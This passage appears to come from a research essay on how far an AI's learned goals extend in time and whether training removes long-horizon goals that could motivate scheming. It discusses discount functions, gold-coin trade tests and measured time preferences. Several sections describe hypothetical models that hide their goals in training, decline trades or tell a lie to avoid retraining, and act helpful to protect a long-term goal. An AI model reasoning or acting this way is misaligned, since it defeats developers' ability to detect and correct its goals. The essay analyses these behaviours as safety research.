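The designers had to choose the smallest and largest discount factors, so they faced the cutoff problem too. They chose the spacing to cover a range of horizons with a limited number of values. The main comparisons in *Never Give Up* vary the number of policies, the sharing of data between them and the strength of the exploration bonus, so we can't infer from the agent's good scores whether logarithmic spacing helped.

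### What the arguments establish

The table applies each argument to an episode of 1,000 steps. The cutoffs on ρ are those of the standard case, the longest horizon for Jeffreys' prior is 10^9 steps, and Jaynes's prior for a probability covers γ from 10^(−9) to 1 − 10^(−9). The last column compares two ranges of long horizons, and a value of 1 means they are equally likely.

| Argument | Resulting density | Ends that need a cutoff | Share with H > 1,000 | Probability of H from 10^3 to 10^4, relative to 10^6 to 10^7 |
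|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit of time is arbitrary | 1/ρ | both | 50% | 1 |
| Ignorance of a probability (Jaynes) | 1/(γ(1−γ)) | both | 33% | 1 |
| Jeffreys' rule, observing lifetimes | 1/((1−γ)√γ) | patient | 62.5% | 1 |
| Jeffreys' rule, fixed number of steps | 1/√(γ(1−γ)) | neither | 2% | 32 |
| Cost of writing a deadline (Rissanen) | 1/(n log₂ n …) | neither | 20% | 3 |

Four of the five arguments make the two ranges equally or almost equally likely, which is decent support for a logarithmic spread over long horizons. An even spread over γ would make the shorter range 1,000 times as likely as the longer one, while an even spread over H would make it a thousandth as likely. None of the arguments supports an even spread over H, so there is little reason to accept the 99.9999% figure it produces. An even spread over γ per step makes sense only for someone who already has evidence that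 horizons are short.

The long-horizon shares still range from 2% to 62.5%, and the arguments that need cutoffs could give almost any share if the cutoffs changed. To claim that most goals are long-horizon before looking at training, someone would have to justify putting a particular amount of probability at the ends of the scale. The most direct way would be to show that goals without a time limit deserve a large point mass. Simplicity alone doesn't show this, because it also supports a point mass on exact myopia.

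## What if learned goals do not discount geometrically?

Every prior over γ assumes that learned goals discount geometrically, so that an outcome loses the same fraction of its weight with each step of delay. Training doesn't guarantee this. A goal might have a deadline, discount steeply at first and hardly at all later, or not concern later outcomes at all. Choosing among these kinds of goals can change the long-horizon share as much as choosing between γ and H.

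### Two goals that agree over ten steps

Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often fit to the choices of people and animals, gives an outcome t steps away a weight of 1/(1+κt). A smaller κ means more patience. With κ = 0.1, an outcome ten steps away has a weight of one half, so the agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. A geometric agent with γ = 0.933 is also indifferent between these two rewards.

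The two agents discount very differently at longer delays. An outcome 1,000 steps away keeps about 1% of its weight for the hyperbolic agent and about 10^(−30) for the geometric one. The earlier scheming bet costs 1 unit now and gives a 10% chance of 1,000 units after 1,000 steps. The hyperbolic agent values the gain at 0.99 units and narrowly refuses, while the geometric agent values it at about 10^(−28) units.

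The implications of a prior depend heavily on the discount family. Suppose the prior is uniform over the weight of the next step, which is γ for a geometric goal and 1/(1+κ) for a hyperbolic one. The bet is then worth accepting under 0.46% of geometric goals and 9% of hyperbolic goals. Horizons exceed 1,000 steps for 0.1% of geometric goals and 100% of hyperbolic ones, because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum and any finite number of steps holds a negligible part of it.

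Hyperbolic discounting can put much of its weight far in the future even when the sum of the weights is finite. Some researchers make the sum finite by raising the hyperbolic weight to a power β slightly above 1. With κ = 1 and β = 1.1, an outcome one step away has less than half the weight of an immediate one, but 37% of the total weight still lies more than about 12,500 steps away. A geometric goal with the same weight on the next step has a horizon of less than two steps.

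Hyperbolic goals can be less patient than geometric ones at short delays, though more patient at long delays. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compares agents that must commit to one of six targets at increasing distances, each with a different gamble as its reward. An agent that cares only about the average reward chooses the second-nearest target under geometric discounting with γ = 0.8 and the nearest under hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1. The same change moves two risk-averse agents to farther targets, one from the third to the fifth and the other from the fourth to the sixth. With κ = 1, the first step of delay halves an outcome's weight, but the tenth multiplies it by 10/11, whereas with γ = 0.8 every step multiplies it by 0.8.

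### Does consistency favour geometric goals?

The best theoretical reason to expect geometric discounting is that it lets an agent keep to its plans. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, but prefers $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. If she still prefers $1 million immediately to $1.1 million a day later when day 365 arrives, she will reverse her second choice.

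Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if its weights on the remaining steps stay in the same proportions as time passes. Suppose an outcome's weight also depends only on its delay. Outcomes that are one and two steps away today will be zero and one step away tomorrow. To keep their weights in the same proportion, the second step of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor as the first. The same is true of every later step, so the discounting must be geometric.

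An agent that violates this condition can do very badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. An agent that cares equally about the present step and the next, and about nothing later, always plans to take the reward at the next step, so it never takes the reward. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4. Training would presumably correct an agent that delayed forever, but this may be a weak pressure towards geometric goals. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have serious problems.

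Consistency also doesn't require geometric discounting if the weights depend on dates instead of delays. An agent that gives full weight to everything before 1 January and none to anything after it will never reverse its plans, nor will an agent with any other fixed list of weights on dates. So we can't identify a goal from the formula 1/(1+κt) until we know whether t is measured from the present or from a fixed starting date. Moghimi and colleagues criticise Fedus and colleagues for overlooking this. To follow its initial hyperbolic plan, an agent needs a policy that changes over time, and Moghimi and colleagues' version with such a policy performed better.

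Geometric discounting is also convenient for engineers. According to Ko and Huh's *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026), most methods that learn to estimate the value of states or actions rely on a formula linking each step's value to the next, and the standard formula fails under other kinds of discounting. But the use of geometric discounting in training algorithms doesn't show that the goals they produce discount geometrically.

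If we allow other families of discount functions, geometric goals become a special case. Let d₁ and d₂ be the weights of outcomes one and two steps away. Geometric goals all lie on the curve d₂ = d₁², which has no area, so a smooth prior over pairs of weights gives them probability zero. A prior over γ puts all its probability on this curve, and that needs a justification just as a point mass on γ = 0 does.

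### Comparing horizons across families

The formula H = 1/(1−γ) applies only to geometric goals, but Leike's ε-effective horizon, which counts the steps until only a fraction ε of the weight remains, lets us compare families. If Γ_t is the total weight of step t and all later steps, then

H_t(ε) = the smallest h for which Γ_{t+h}/Γ_t ≤ ε.

For geometric discounting, this is the same at every age t, but in other families it can shrink or grow as the agent ages. The table uses ε = 1/2, so it shows how many steps hold half of the remaining weight.

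| Family | Weight at step t of an outcome at step s | Steps holding half the weight | Keeps to its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(s−t) | 693 for γ = 0.999 | yes |
| Sliding deadline | 1 for the next n steps, then 0 | n/2 | no |
| Fixed deadline | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m−t+1)/2, shrinking with age | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(s−t)) | unlimited | no |
| Power, with exponent 2 | 1/s² | about t, growing with age | yes |
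| No discounting | 1 | unlimited | yes |

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results only to discount sequences that decay faster than some geometric sequence, for which a single upper limit on the effective horizon holds at every age. Power discounting has no such limit. Its weight is s^(−β) with β above 1, and its effective horizon at age t is about (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1)t, so an agent twice as old looks twice as far ahead.

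Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds a planning horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age appealing because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance. He remarks that people aged k years seldom plan for more than about the next k years. In one of his examples, step s has weight 1/(s(s+1)). The weights from step t onwards add up to 1/t, so exactly half of the remaining weight lies in the next t steps.

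Under these weights, an agent refuses the scheming bet until it is 111 steps old and accepts it from then on, although its goal never changes. Whether the goal counts as long-horizon also depends on the agent's age. With ε = 37%, which roughly matches H for geometric goals, the goal's horizon passes 1,000 steps when the agent is about 580 steps old. A system whose internal clock kept running after training would look further ahead in use than it ever had in training.

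Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that behaved this way. The agent used power discounting with β = 1.01, and at each step it could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave 1,000 at the sixth step. For about 100 steps, it took only the immediate reward. It then alternated between the two, spending less and less time on the immediate reward, until it pursued only the large one. Over 200 steps it collected 15,412, compared with 792 for a purely myopic policy and 33,000 for a purely far-sighted one.

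However, their formula doesn't explain the agent's early myopia. At the first step, a reward at step six has about 16% of the weight of an immediate one, so the 1,000 is worth about 160, while a reward of 4 at each of the six steps is worth less than 10 in total. The agent should therefore have been far-sighted from the start. The planner may be responsible, since it used random sampling and Lamont and colleagues had to adjust the sampling settings for power discounting. The simulation illustrates what a growing horizon would look like, but it is poor evidence that power discounting caused the switch.

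### An episode-limited goal is a deadline

Suppose a model wants as many gold coins as possible by the end of a 1,000-step episode and gives no weight to coins after that. No value of γ describes this goal, because any γ above zero gives some weight to step 1,001, and γ = 0 gives none to step 2. A prior over γ therefore leaves out episode-limited goals, although they are among the main alternatives to scheming.

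Geometric goals don't approximate such a goal well either. To have no more than 1% of its weight after step 1,000, a geometric goal needs a horizon of at most about 217 steps, so at the start of the episode it gives step 500 only 10% of full weight. A geometric goal with a horizon of 1,000 steps gives more weight to the end of the episode, but 37% of its weight falls after the episode is over.

A fixed deadline would also confuse an experimenter trying to measure γ. At step 900, the coin collector would turn down 1 coin now for 2 in ten steps, which suggests a γ above 0.933. At step 995, it would take the 1 coin, which suggests a γ below 0.933. At step 1,000, it would act like an exactly myopic agent.

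To include deadlines in a prior, we have to decide what fraction of goals have them and how long they are. Under the prior based on a number's description length, 20% of deadlines exceed 1,000 steps. Suppose half of all goals have these deadlines and the rest discount geometrically. If the geometric goals follow the log-uniform prior over H, the overall share of long-horizon goals falls from 67% to 43%. If they follow the uniform prior over γ, it rises from 0.1% to 10%. The fraction of goals with deadlines therefore matters as much as the spread over γ, and the arguments for particular parameterizations don't help us estimate it.

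A model may also renew its deadline whenever a new episode starts. At step 999, it would give no weight to step 1,001, but two steps later it would give that step full weight. This is inconsistent in Lattimore and Hutter's sense. Such a model would sacrifice any number of coins in the next episode for one more coin in this one. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent aware of its own inconsistency may try to restrict its later choices, like a recovering alcoholic who pours away the alcohol in the morning. A hyperbolic agent has this motive because it cares about the distant future and can foresee that it will act less patiently when the time comes. A model with a renewing deadline has no such motive across episodes, because during one episode it doesn't care what it will do in the next.

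### Goals with no delay to discount

Carlsmith describes a model that wants its answer to be honest and is indifferent to what follows. This goal involves no discounting, but it is easy to confuse with exact myopia (γ = 0). If the answer is 500 tokens long and each token is a step, an agent with γ = 0 would care only about the token it was producing. The honest model cares about all 500 steps, so it may plan the whole answer in advance to keep the last sentence from making the first one misleading. Its concern stops after those steps because the answer is finished.

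A model that values honesty could want each answer to be honest, or it could want to give as many honest answers as possible over all time. The second goal covers the distant future and could motivate scheming. For example, the model might tell one lie to avoid being retrained, since this would let it give many honest answers later. A model that just wants its present answer to be honest has no reason to tell that lie.

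The long-horizon shares calculated from γ or H apply only to goals about outcomes over time. If half of all goals are local, like the honesty goal, and 67% of the rest are long-horizon, then only about 33% of all goals are long-horizon.

If an agent doesn't discount and can receive rewards forever, the total may be infinite, and then it can't rank its options by their totals. Even when the total is finite, there may be no best plan. Hutter describes an agent that can collect a single reward, which grows towards 1 the longer it waits. With a finite lifetime, it should wait until the end. As the lifetime grows without limit, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never collects the reward. A perfectly patient schemer might have a similar problem if its chances of success kept improving, because it would always have a reason to postpone its attempt.

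The sum stays finite for a goal the model can complete, such as solving one maths problem. If the solution is worth 1 whenever it arrives, the total can't exceed 1. But without discounting, the model would be indifferent between solving the problem now and solving it in a century, provided both were certain.

### Counting goals and averaging their concern

Although a uniform prior over γ makes only 0.1% of goals long-horizon for a 1,000-step episode, the average of those goals is hyperbolic and has an unlimited horizon. The average weight of an outcome t steps away is

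∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1+t),

which is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1. Adding up these averages over all delays gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The first 1,000 terms add up to about 7.5, and the next 999,000 add another 6.9. This sum is also the mean effective horizon, since each goal's H is the sum of its own weights. The median horizon under this prior is two steps, while the mean is infinite.

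A small minority of goals contributes nearly all of the average weight at long delays. For an outcome 1,000 steps away, the 0.1% of goals with H above 1,000 contribute 63% of that weight, and the 1% with H above 100 contribute more than 99.99%.

The same mathematics relates discounting to risk. Fedus and colleagues, building on a 1998 result by Sozou, consider an agent that doesn't discount but faces a constant risk of dying at an unknown rate λ. If its prior over λ is exponential with mean k, its chance of surviving t steps is

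∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt).

When the values are finite, this agent ranks policies exactly as does an agent that faces no risk and discounts hyperbolically with κ = k. Other priors give other discount functions, such as (1−e^(−kt))/(kt) for a uniform prior over rates from 0 to k. Only a known rate gives geometric discounting. A uniform prior over γ is an exponential prior over ρ with a mean of 1, so its average weight of 1/(1+t) is the case k = 1.

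Fedus and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that chooses among paths, where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. The risk of dying varied from one attempt to the next. The agent combined value estimates for many discount factors and predicted the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ they tried.

This equivalence makes a hyperbolic goal hard to distinguish from an undiscounted goal combined with uncertainty about survival. The difference may appear as the agent learns. If an agent with the undiscounted goal starts with k = 1 and survives 1,000 steps, it should conclude that the risk is probably low, and its k falls to 1/1,001. An outcome then has to be 1,001 steps away, instead of one, to lose half its weight, so the agent becomes more far-sighted even though its goal stays the same.

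Averages can mislead us about how many systems would scheme. Suppose we raise the prize in the scheming bet from 1,000 units to 20,000. An agent with the average weights values the gamble at about 2 and accepts it, but more than 99% of the goals in the average would lead an agent to refuse. If training gives a system one goal with a single γ, the counting argument depends on the share of goals that would lead an agent to accept. The average would matter for other questions, such as how much total weight a large population of systems gives to the distant future.

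The average also matters if a single system has many drives. Carlsmith thinks a model's motives may begin as a mix of heuristics and competing impulses. Suppose a system has 100 equally strong drives whose weights add up, 99 with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.999. In choices over ten steps, it behaves as if its γ were about 0.902. That γ would give an outcome 1,000 steps away a weight of about 10^(−45), but the actual weight is 0.0037, almost all of it from the drive with γ = 0.999. The system refuses the original scheming bet, but it would accept if the prize were three times as large.

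## How far does training override the prior?

Training can override almost any prior over horizons if long-horizon goals sometimes reduce the model's reward, but it has no effect if they never do. In a simple calculation, 500 chances to reveal a long-horizon goal lower its probability from 67% to 1.3% under the log-uniform prior over H, but only from 99.9999% to 99.98% under the uniform prior over H. A model that understands its training may never reveal such a goal, and training would then leave the goal's probability at its prior value.

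### The gold-coin trade

Suppose training rewards gold coins collected during an episode, and the model has learned the goal of getting gold coins over all time. As long as it has no information about other episodes, or can't affect them, it behaves exactly like a model whose goal is to get only this episode's coins. The two goals then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. They lead to different behaviour when the model can give up coins now for more coins after the episode. If it makes this trade, it earns less reward, and gradient descent changes it.

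Carlsmith points out that developers can create such trades deliberately. They can offer the model a chance to give up coins during the episode for coins after it, and train it not to accept. Even without such tests, a goal that extends past the episode may reduce the model's reward somewhat, because the model wastes effort on consequences that training doesn't measure.

This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, a model that wants coins over all time may refuse the trade to protect its goal. Carlsmith also imagines a scientist AI that already understands its training when it develops a wish to learn as much as possible about the universe. In that case, there is no period when the model has the goal but doesn't know to hide it.

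### Updating on 500 chances

Suppose a model has 500 chances to make the gold-coin trade. If its goal is long-horizon, it takes each chance with probability 1%, and otherwise it never trades. A model with a long-horizon goal then has probability 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, of never trading, while a model with any other goal has probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore also about 0.0066, so if the model never trades, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a long-horizon goal by that number.

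The table uses the priors of the standard case, with an episode of 1,000 steps. The log-uniform prior over H starts with odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying by 0.0066 gives 0.013 to 1, a probability of 1.3%. The uniform prior over H starts with odds of about a million to 1, which the same factor reduces to about 6,600 to 1.

| Probability spread evenly over | Before training | After 100 chances | After 500 chances | After 2,000 chances |
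|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.0007% | below 0.000001% |
| H | 99.9999% | 99.9997% | 99.98% | 0.2% |
| ln H | 66.7% | 42% | 1.3% | below 0.000001% |
| ln ρ | 50% | 27% | 0.7% | below 0.000001% |

It takes 69 chances to bring the log-uniform prior over H below 50%, and 1,375 to do the same for the uniform prior. Large differences between priors can therefore make a modest difference to the evidence needed to overcome them.

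However, the result is sensitive to the assumed 1%. If a long-horizon goal leads to the trade only once in 1,000 chances, 500 chances lower the log-uniform share only to 55%. The result also depends on the assumption that other models never trade. If they do so by mistake 0.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.08 and the share falls only to 14%.

The update also applies only to goals under which the trades offered are worthwhile. Suppose each trade costs 1 coin now and brings 3 coins 5,000 steps later. Under a geometric goal, the trade is worthwhile if 3γ^5000 is above 1, which requires a horizon of more than about 4,550 steps. Goals with horizons between 1,000 and 4,550 steps are long-horizon but favor refusing, so the trades provide no evidence against them. Even if training eliminated every goal that favors accepting, 18% of the remaining goals would be long-horizon under the log-uniform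 prior over H, and 78% under the uniform prior over H. These long-horizon goals give little weight to the distant future, so they are less worrying than their share suggests. Developers would need trades with larger or earlier gains to get evidence against them.

Treating training as evidence also assumes that training works like a filter, discarding any goal that leads to a trade. Gradient descent instead modifies the model in small steps. It might shorten the goal's horizon, or it might teach the model to refuse trades that look like the ones in training without changing the goal. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether adversarial training would be varied and thorough enough to remove such goals reliably.

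The goal may also change after training has tested it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model reflects on its mix of impulses towards coins and concludes that it "really wants" the most coins over all time. Trades it refused before this reflection would be weak evidence about the goal it ended up with. He doubts that we should expect this by default, since some people don't reflect on their goals in this way, and many who do reflect this way still choose short-term goals.

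### If the model declines every trade

A patient model may have a good reason to decline a trade of 1 coin now for 50 coins later. Suppose it expects that accepting would lead training to change its goal, and that this change would lose it 1,000 future coins. If the gain and the loss would come at the same time, the model should decline however patient it is.

If every model with a long-horizon goal reasons this way, the likelihood ratio is 1. The posterior then equals the prior whether there are 500 chances or 500 million, so all the differences between parameterizations remain.

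A mixed case is more plausible, and it limits what further training can do. Suppose that one in ten models with long-horizon goals always declines, while the others trade 1% of the time. Under the log-uniform prior over H, 500 chances lower the long-horizon share from 66.7% to 17.5%, and more chances can never lower it below 16.7%. After the first 500, about 94% of the remaining long-horizon goals belong to models that always decline. Most of the drop comes from eliminating long-horizon goals that models would have shown anyway.

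### When training favours patience

The likelihood ratio can also exceed 1, in which case good performance is evidence for a long-horizon goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is to satisfy its curiosity during the episode. Training rewards helpfulness, so pursuing this goal lowers the model's reward. Gradient descent could correct the goal or extend its horizon. If it extended the horizon, the model's goal would be to satisfy its curiosity over all time, and the model might be helpful for now to protect that goal.

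To see how strong this effect could be, suppose one goal in 100 is about what training rewards, and such goals earn high reward at any horizon. Suppose other goals earn high reward only if they are long-horizon, because long-horizon goals motivate scheming. Long-horizon goals then make up 9.1% of the goals that earn high reward if their prior share was 0.1%, and 99.5% if it was 66.7%. This is an extreme case because it assumes that every long-horizon goal motivates scheming and that the model schemes well.

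Gradient descent may not be able to find this route. It makes tiny changes, so each small step towards patience would have to increase reward. Carlsmith compares the problem to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. In the earlier scheming bet, the model gives up 1 unit for a 10% chance of 1,000 units after 1,000 steps. Increasing its horizon from 100 to 110 steps raises the present value of the gain from 0.004 to 0.011 units. That is still far less than the 1 unit it would give up, so its behaviour and its reward barely change. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a space with very many dimensions are unreliable, as they were when people thought it implausible that eyes could evolve.

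Longer episodes might make patience more likely too. Carlsmith notes that training penalizes a model for giving up reward equally whether episodes last five minutes or a month. But a model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice thinking about distant consequences, and he suspects this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

Developers may also reward patience on purpose. They can't wait a year to score every attempt at raising a company's annual profit, so they might score short attempts by their expected results. A model that cares about next year's profit could do well. But the scores are only guesses, so Carlsmith worries that developers couldn't tell the long-term goal they want from similar ones. For example, they might not notice that a profitable plan would also harm other people.

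Selection between models can have a similar effect. In the older experiments that Carlsmith cites, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating costs an agent half a point at the current step and gives it one more point at the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. Without selection between models, a training algorithm with γ = 0 taught the agents to defect.

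Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. They did so even when selection happened after every step, so selection over a longer period can't be the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because of a correlation between steps. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it tends to have a higher score. The same correlation can explain why Q-learning agents learned to cooperate in three runs out of five without any selection between them.

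They mostly prevented this by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also changed users' interests more.

These experiments show that setting γ = 0 in the algorithm doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that the agents acquired patient goals. In the experiment with population-based training, each agent's policy was a single number that determined how often it defected, so it couldn't encode a goal separate from that habit. Cooperation also yields a higher discounted return than defection for any agent with γ above 0.5, a horizon of just two steps.

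### Recovering a discount factor from choices

Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer from decisions how patient a person or firm is. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit Charles Manski with showing in 1993 that choices alone can't generally determine both what an agent values and how much it discounts the future. Magnac and Thesmar studied what extra assumptions would help in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002).

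Suppose a coding agent writes tests before submitting its work 88% of the time. In the standard model, which adds random variation to the value of each option, writing tests is then worth 2 units more to the agent than skipping them. Suppose also that writing tests leads to an outcome worth 4 units one step later. Three explanations then predict the same behaviour. If γ = 0.5, the later outcome fully explains the choice. If γ = 0, the agent must like writing tests for its own sake, by 2 units. If γ = 0.9, it must dislike writing them, by 1.6 units.

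This holds beyond the example. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates Magnac and Thesmar's result for agents that move between states and choose repeatedly. Once we fix the value of one option as a reference, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 has exactly one set of values for the other options that fits the choices perfectly. To find these values, we turn the choice frequencies into differences in total value, subtract the discounted value of what follows, and treat the remainder as the immediate value of each option.

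More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it determines the choice frequencies more precisely without ruling out any γ. For a learned goal, the posterior over γ then depends on how plausible we initially found each of those sets of values. If we think the coding agent is unlikely to enjoy or dislike writing tests, we should favour γ near 0.5. We can't treat the prior over patience and the prior over what goals are about separately here, even if they were independent before training.

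Economists often look for two situations that have the same immediate value but different futures. Abbring and Daljord discuss a US health insurance study in which patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A myopic patient would cut her spending only after reaching the $2,510 threshold. A forward-looking patient would start cutting as she approached it late in the year, even though each drug still cost her the same. The gold-coin trade has the same structure because it changes what the model can get after the episode.

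Even a comparison of this kind may not settle the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, it leaves a set of separate possible values, with only a finite number below any limit short of 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two options, both γ = 0.34 (a horizon of 1.5 steps) and γ = 0.95 (20 steps) fit the data. An impatient agent facing a large difference in future value can respond in the same way as a patient agent facing a small one. A stronger assumption from Magnac and Thesmar gives a single value of 0.31 for the same data, but Abbring and Daljord think it is hard to justify in practice because it restricts a mixture of present and future values.

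The same ambiguity affects a model that refuses every gold-coin trade. It may not care about later coins, or it may care a great deal and expect to lose as much by accepting as it would gain. Abbring and Daljord note that choices can show no response to the future even when the discount factor is positive, if the differences in future value cancel out. A scheming model's beliefs about training would make them cancel out.

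Some decisions do fit only one discount factor. Abbring and Daljord use a well-known study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how old the previous engine was. If we can also find two mileages at which running the bus costs the same but the future prospects differ, only one discount factor fits his choices. Developers might build similar tests, with an option that wipes out the effects of everything the model did before.

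Economists can also measure discounting when people know which period is the last. People have no future to consider in that period, so economists can infer from their choices what they value immediately. If those values stay the same, economists can then infer from choices in the period before how much people discount. This method would be risky for a learned goal, because the final step of an episode is the last period only for a model that cares about nothing beyond the episode. If the model had a beyond-episode goal, an experimenter who assumed that nothing followed would mistake its interest in the future for an immediate liking of whatever it did at the final step.

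Other choices carry no information about patience. If a firm can enter or leave a market for free, it can choose the most profitable option in each period, whatever its discount factor. In much of training, the model may likewise have few chances to gain later by doing worse now.

Goals that don't discount geometrically are even harder to measure. *Present bias*, for example, is extra weight on the present on top of ordinary discounting, so it adds a second number to estimate. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), identifying both numbers requires at least two comparisons between situations with the same immediate value.

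### The distribution that a network supplies

If choices leave γ undetermined, the structure of the network might still make some values more likely than others. A network that needs a number between 0 and 1 often produces it with the logistic function, γ = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w can be any real number. The horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), so w = ln(γ/(1 − γ)) = ln(H − 1). If w is a single weight, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, then ln(H − 1) has the same distribution, centred on a horizon of two steps.

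For γ to exceed 0.999, w must exceed ln 999, or about 6.9. If w is centred on zero, the probability of this is about 2.5 × 10^(−12) for s = 1, 0.03% for s = 2, 8% for s = 5 and 24% for s = 10, and it approaches 50% as s grows. Moving the centre to 5 with s = 1 raises the probability to 2.8%, an increase of about ten billion times.

The network's structure doesn't remove the need for a prior, because we still have to choose a centre, a spread and a formula for γ. Small changes to any of these can greatly change the long-horizon share. No one appears to have shown that trained models store a discount factor in this form, or even as a single number.

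Some networks do output a discount factor, but it belongs to the learning algorithm rather than to a learned goal. In *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a small network uses the logistic function to choose a discount factor for each state, rescaled to lie between 0.900 and 0.999, which limits the horizon to 1,000 steps. If the logistic function's input were normal with s = 1, only about 1% of horizons would exceed 100 steps, compared with 41% if s = 10.

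Training moved these discount factors to very different values depending on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate the value of a state and compare it with the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Wang and colleagues first trained γ to reduce the squared difference between the two. A low γ can reduce this difference by giving less weight to the estimate of the next state, whether or not the future matters for the task.

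They tested this on a simulated robot navigation task, with five runs for each version, and measured the chosen discount factor γ on 2,048 states. Under the squared-difference loss, γ averaged about 0.911 and hardly varied between states. Without extra penalties that discouraged extreme values, γ fell to its minimum of 0.900 in every state. They also tried a loss that compares the one-step estimate with a return over several steps, calculated with a separate discount factor that the network can't directly change. Under this loss, γ averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states. That average corresponds to a horizon of about 34 steps, compared with 11 under the first loss.

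In this case the loss overrode whatever distribution the initial weights supplied and produced a point mass, which no smooth prior could do. But the point was the lower limit that Wang and colleagues had chosen, so the result doesn't show that γ would have fallen to exact myopia without that limit. The loss also acted directly on γ, whereas ordinary training can change a goal's patience only through the model's behaviour.

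### Short horizons and overfitting

Short planning horizons can also help a patient agent when it has little data. Jiang and colleagues, who proved that more policies can be optimal at higher discount factors, tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. They judged every policy at γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. The planner learned how each environment worked from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions, then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 datasets for each environment and amount of data.

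The best discount factor for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a search algorithm that samples possible futures. The algorithm did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and that number rose as it took more samples.

They also prove an upper limit on how much value the planner loses, which is easier to read in terms of horizons. If the planner uses horizon H, we judge it at horizon H_eval, and the largest reward is R_max, the loss is with high probability at most

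R_max × [(H_eval − H) + 2εH²],

where ε measures the error from limited data and is roughly proportional to 1/√n for n samples of each action in each state. The first part is the cost of ignoring later rewards. The second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows with the square of the horizon. If we ignore the small effect of H on ε, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4ε), so four times as much data doubles the best horizon. For an environment with ten states and two actions, and a guarantee that holds 95% of the time, this gives a horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 samples and 19 steps with 40,000. The formula is very cautious, so these figures illustrate how the horizon grows with data rather than what a planner should actually use.

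If training rewards performance over a long period, it may favour short-sighted planning at first and longer planning as the system's predictions improve. The system's planning horizon would then change even if its goal stayed the same. A system that cares about the distant future but can't predict it may refuse to trade gold coins now for more later, because it doubts that the later coins will arrive. Its refusals would be weak evidence of an impatient goal, and it might start accepting the trade once it could predict better.

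## What time preferences have been measured in trained models, people and animals?

Researchers have measured how language models, people and monkeys choose between sooner and later rewards, but the results don't supply a prior over the horizons of learned goals. The delay that halves a reward's value ranges from about 7 seconds for monkeys in one task to 18 years for a language model advising a user. For one model, Qwen3-8B, it falls from 625 days to 18 days when the questions change. Measured rates are less skewed on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, which mildly supports a logarithmic prior. But nobody appears to have measured how far into the future a trained model's own goal extends.

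### Language models choosing between sums of money

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a multiple of it 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the multiple at which the model was indifferent. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year gives money a year away half the weight of money now. They fitted a geometric and a hyperbolic curve to these weights. The hyperbola followed GPT-4o's choices closely, unlike the geometric curve, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models became more capable. They take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

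Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve, so the trend covers only the models whose answers did. They also found that rewording, translation and different option labels hardly changed the models' preferences, but they tested this on preferences in general, not on the choices about delay.

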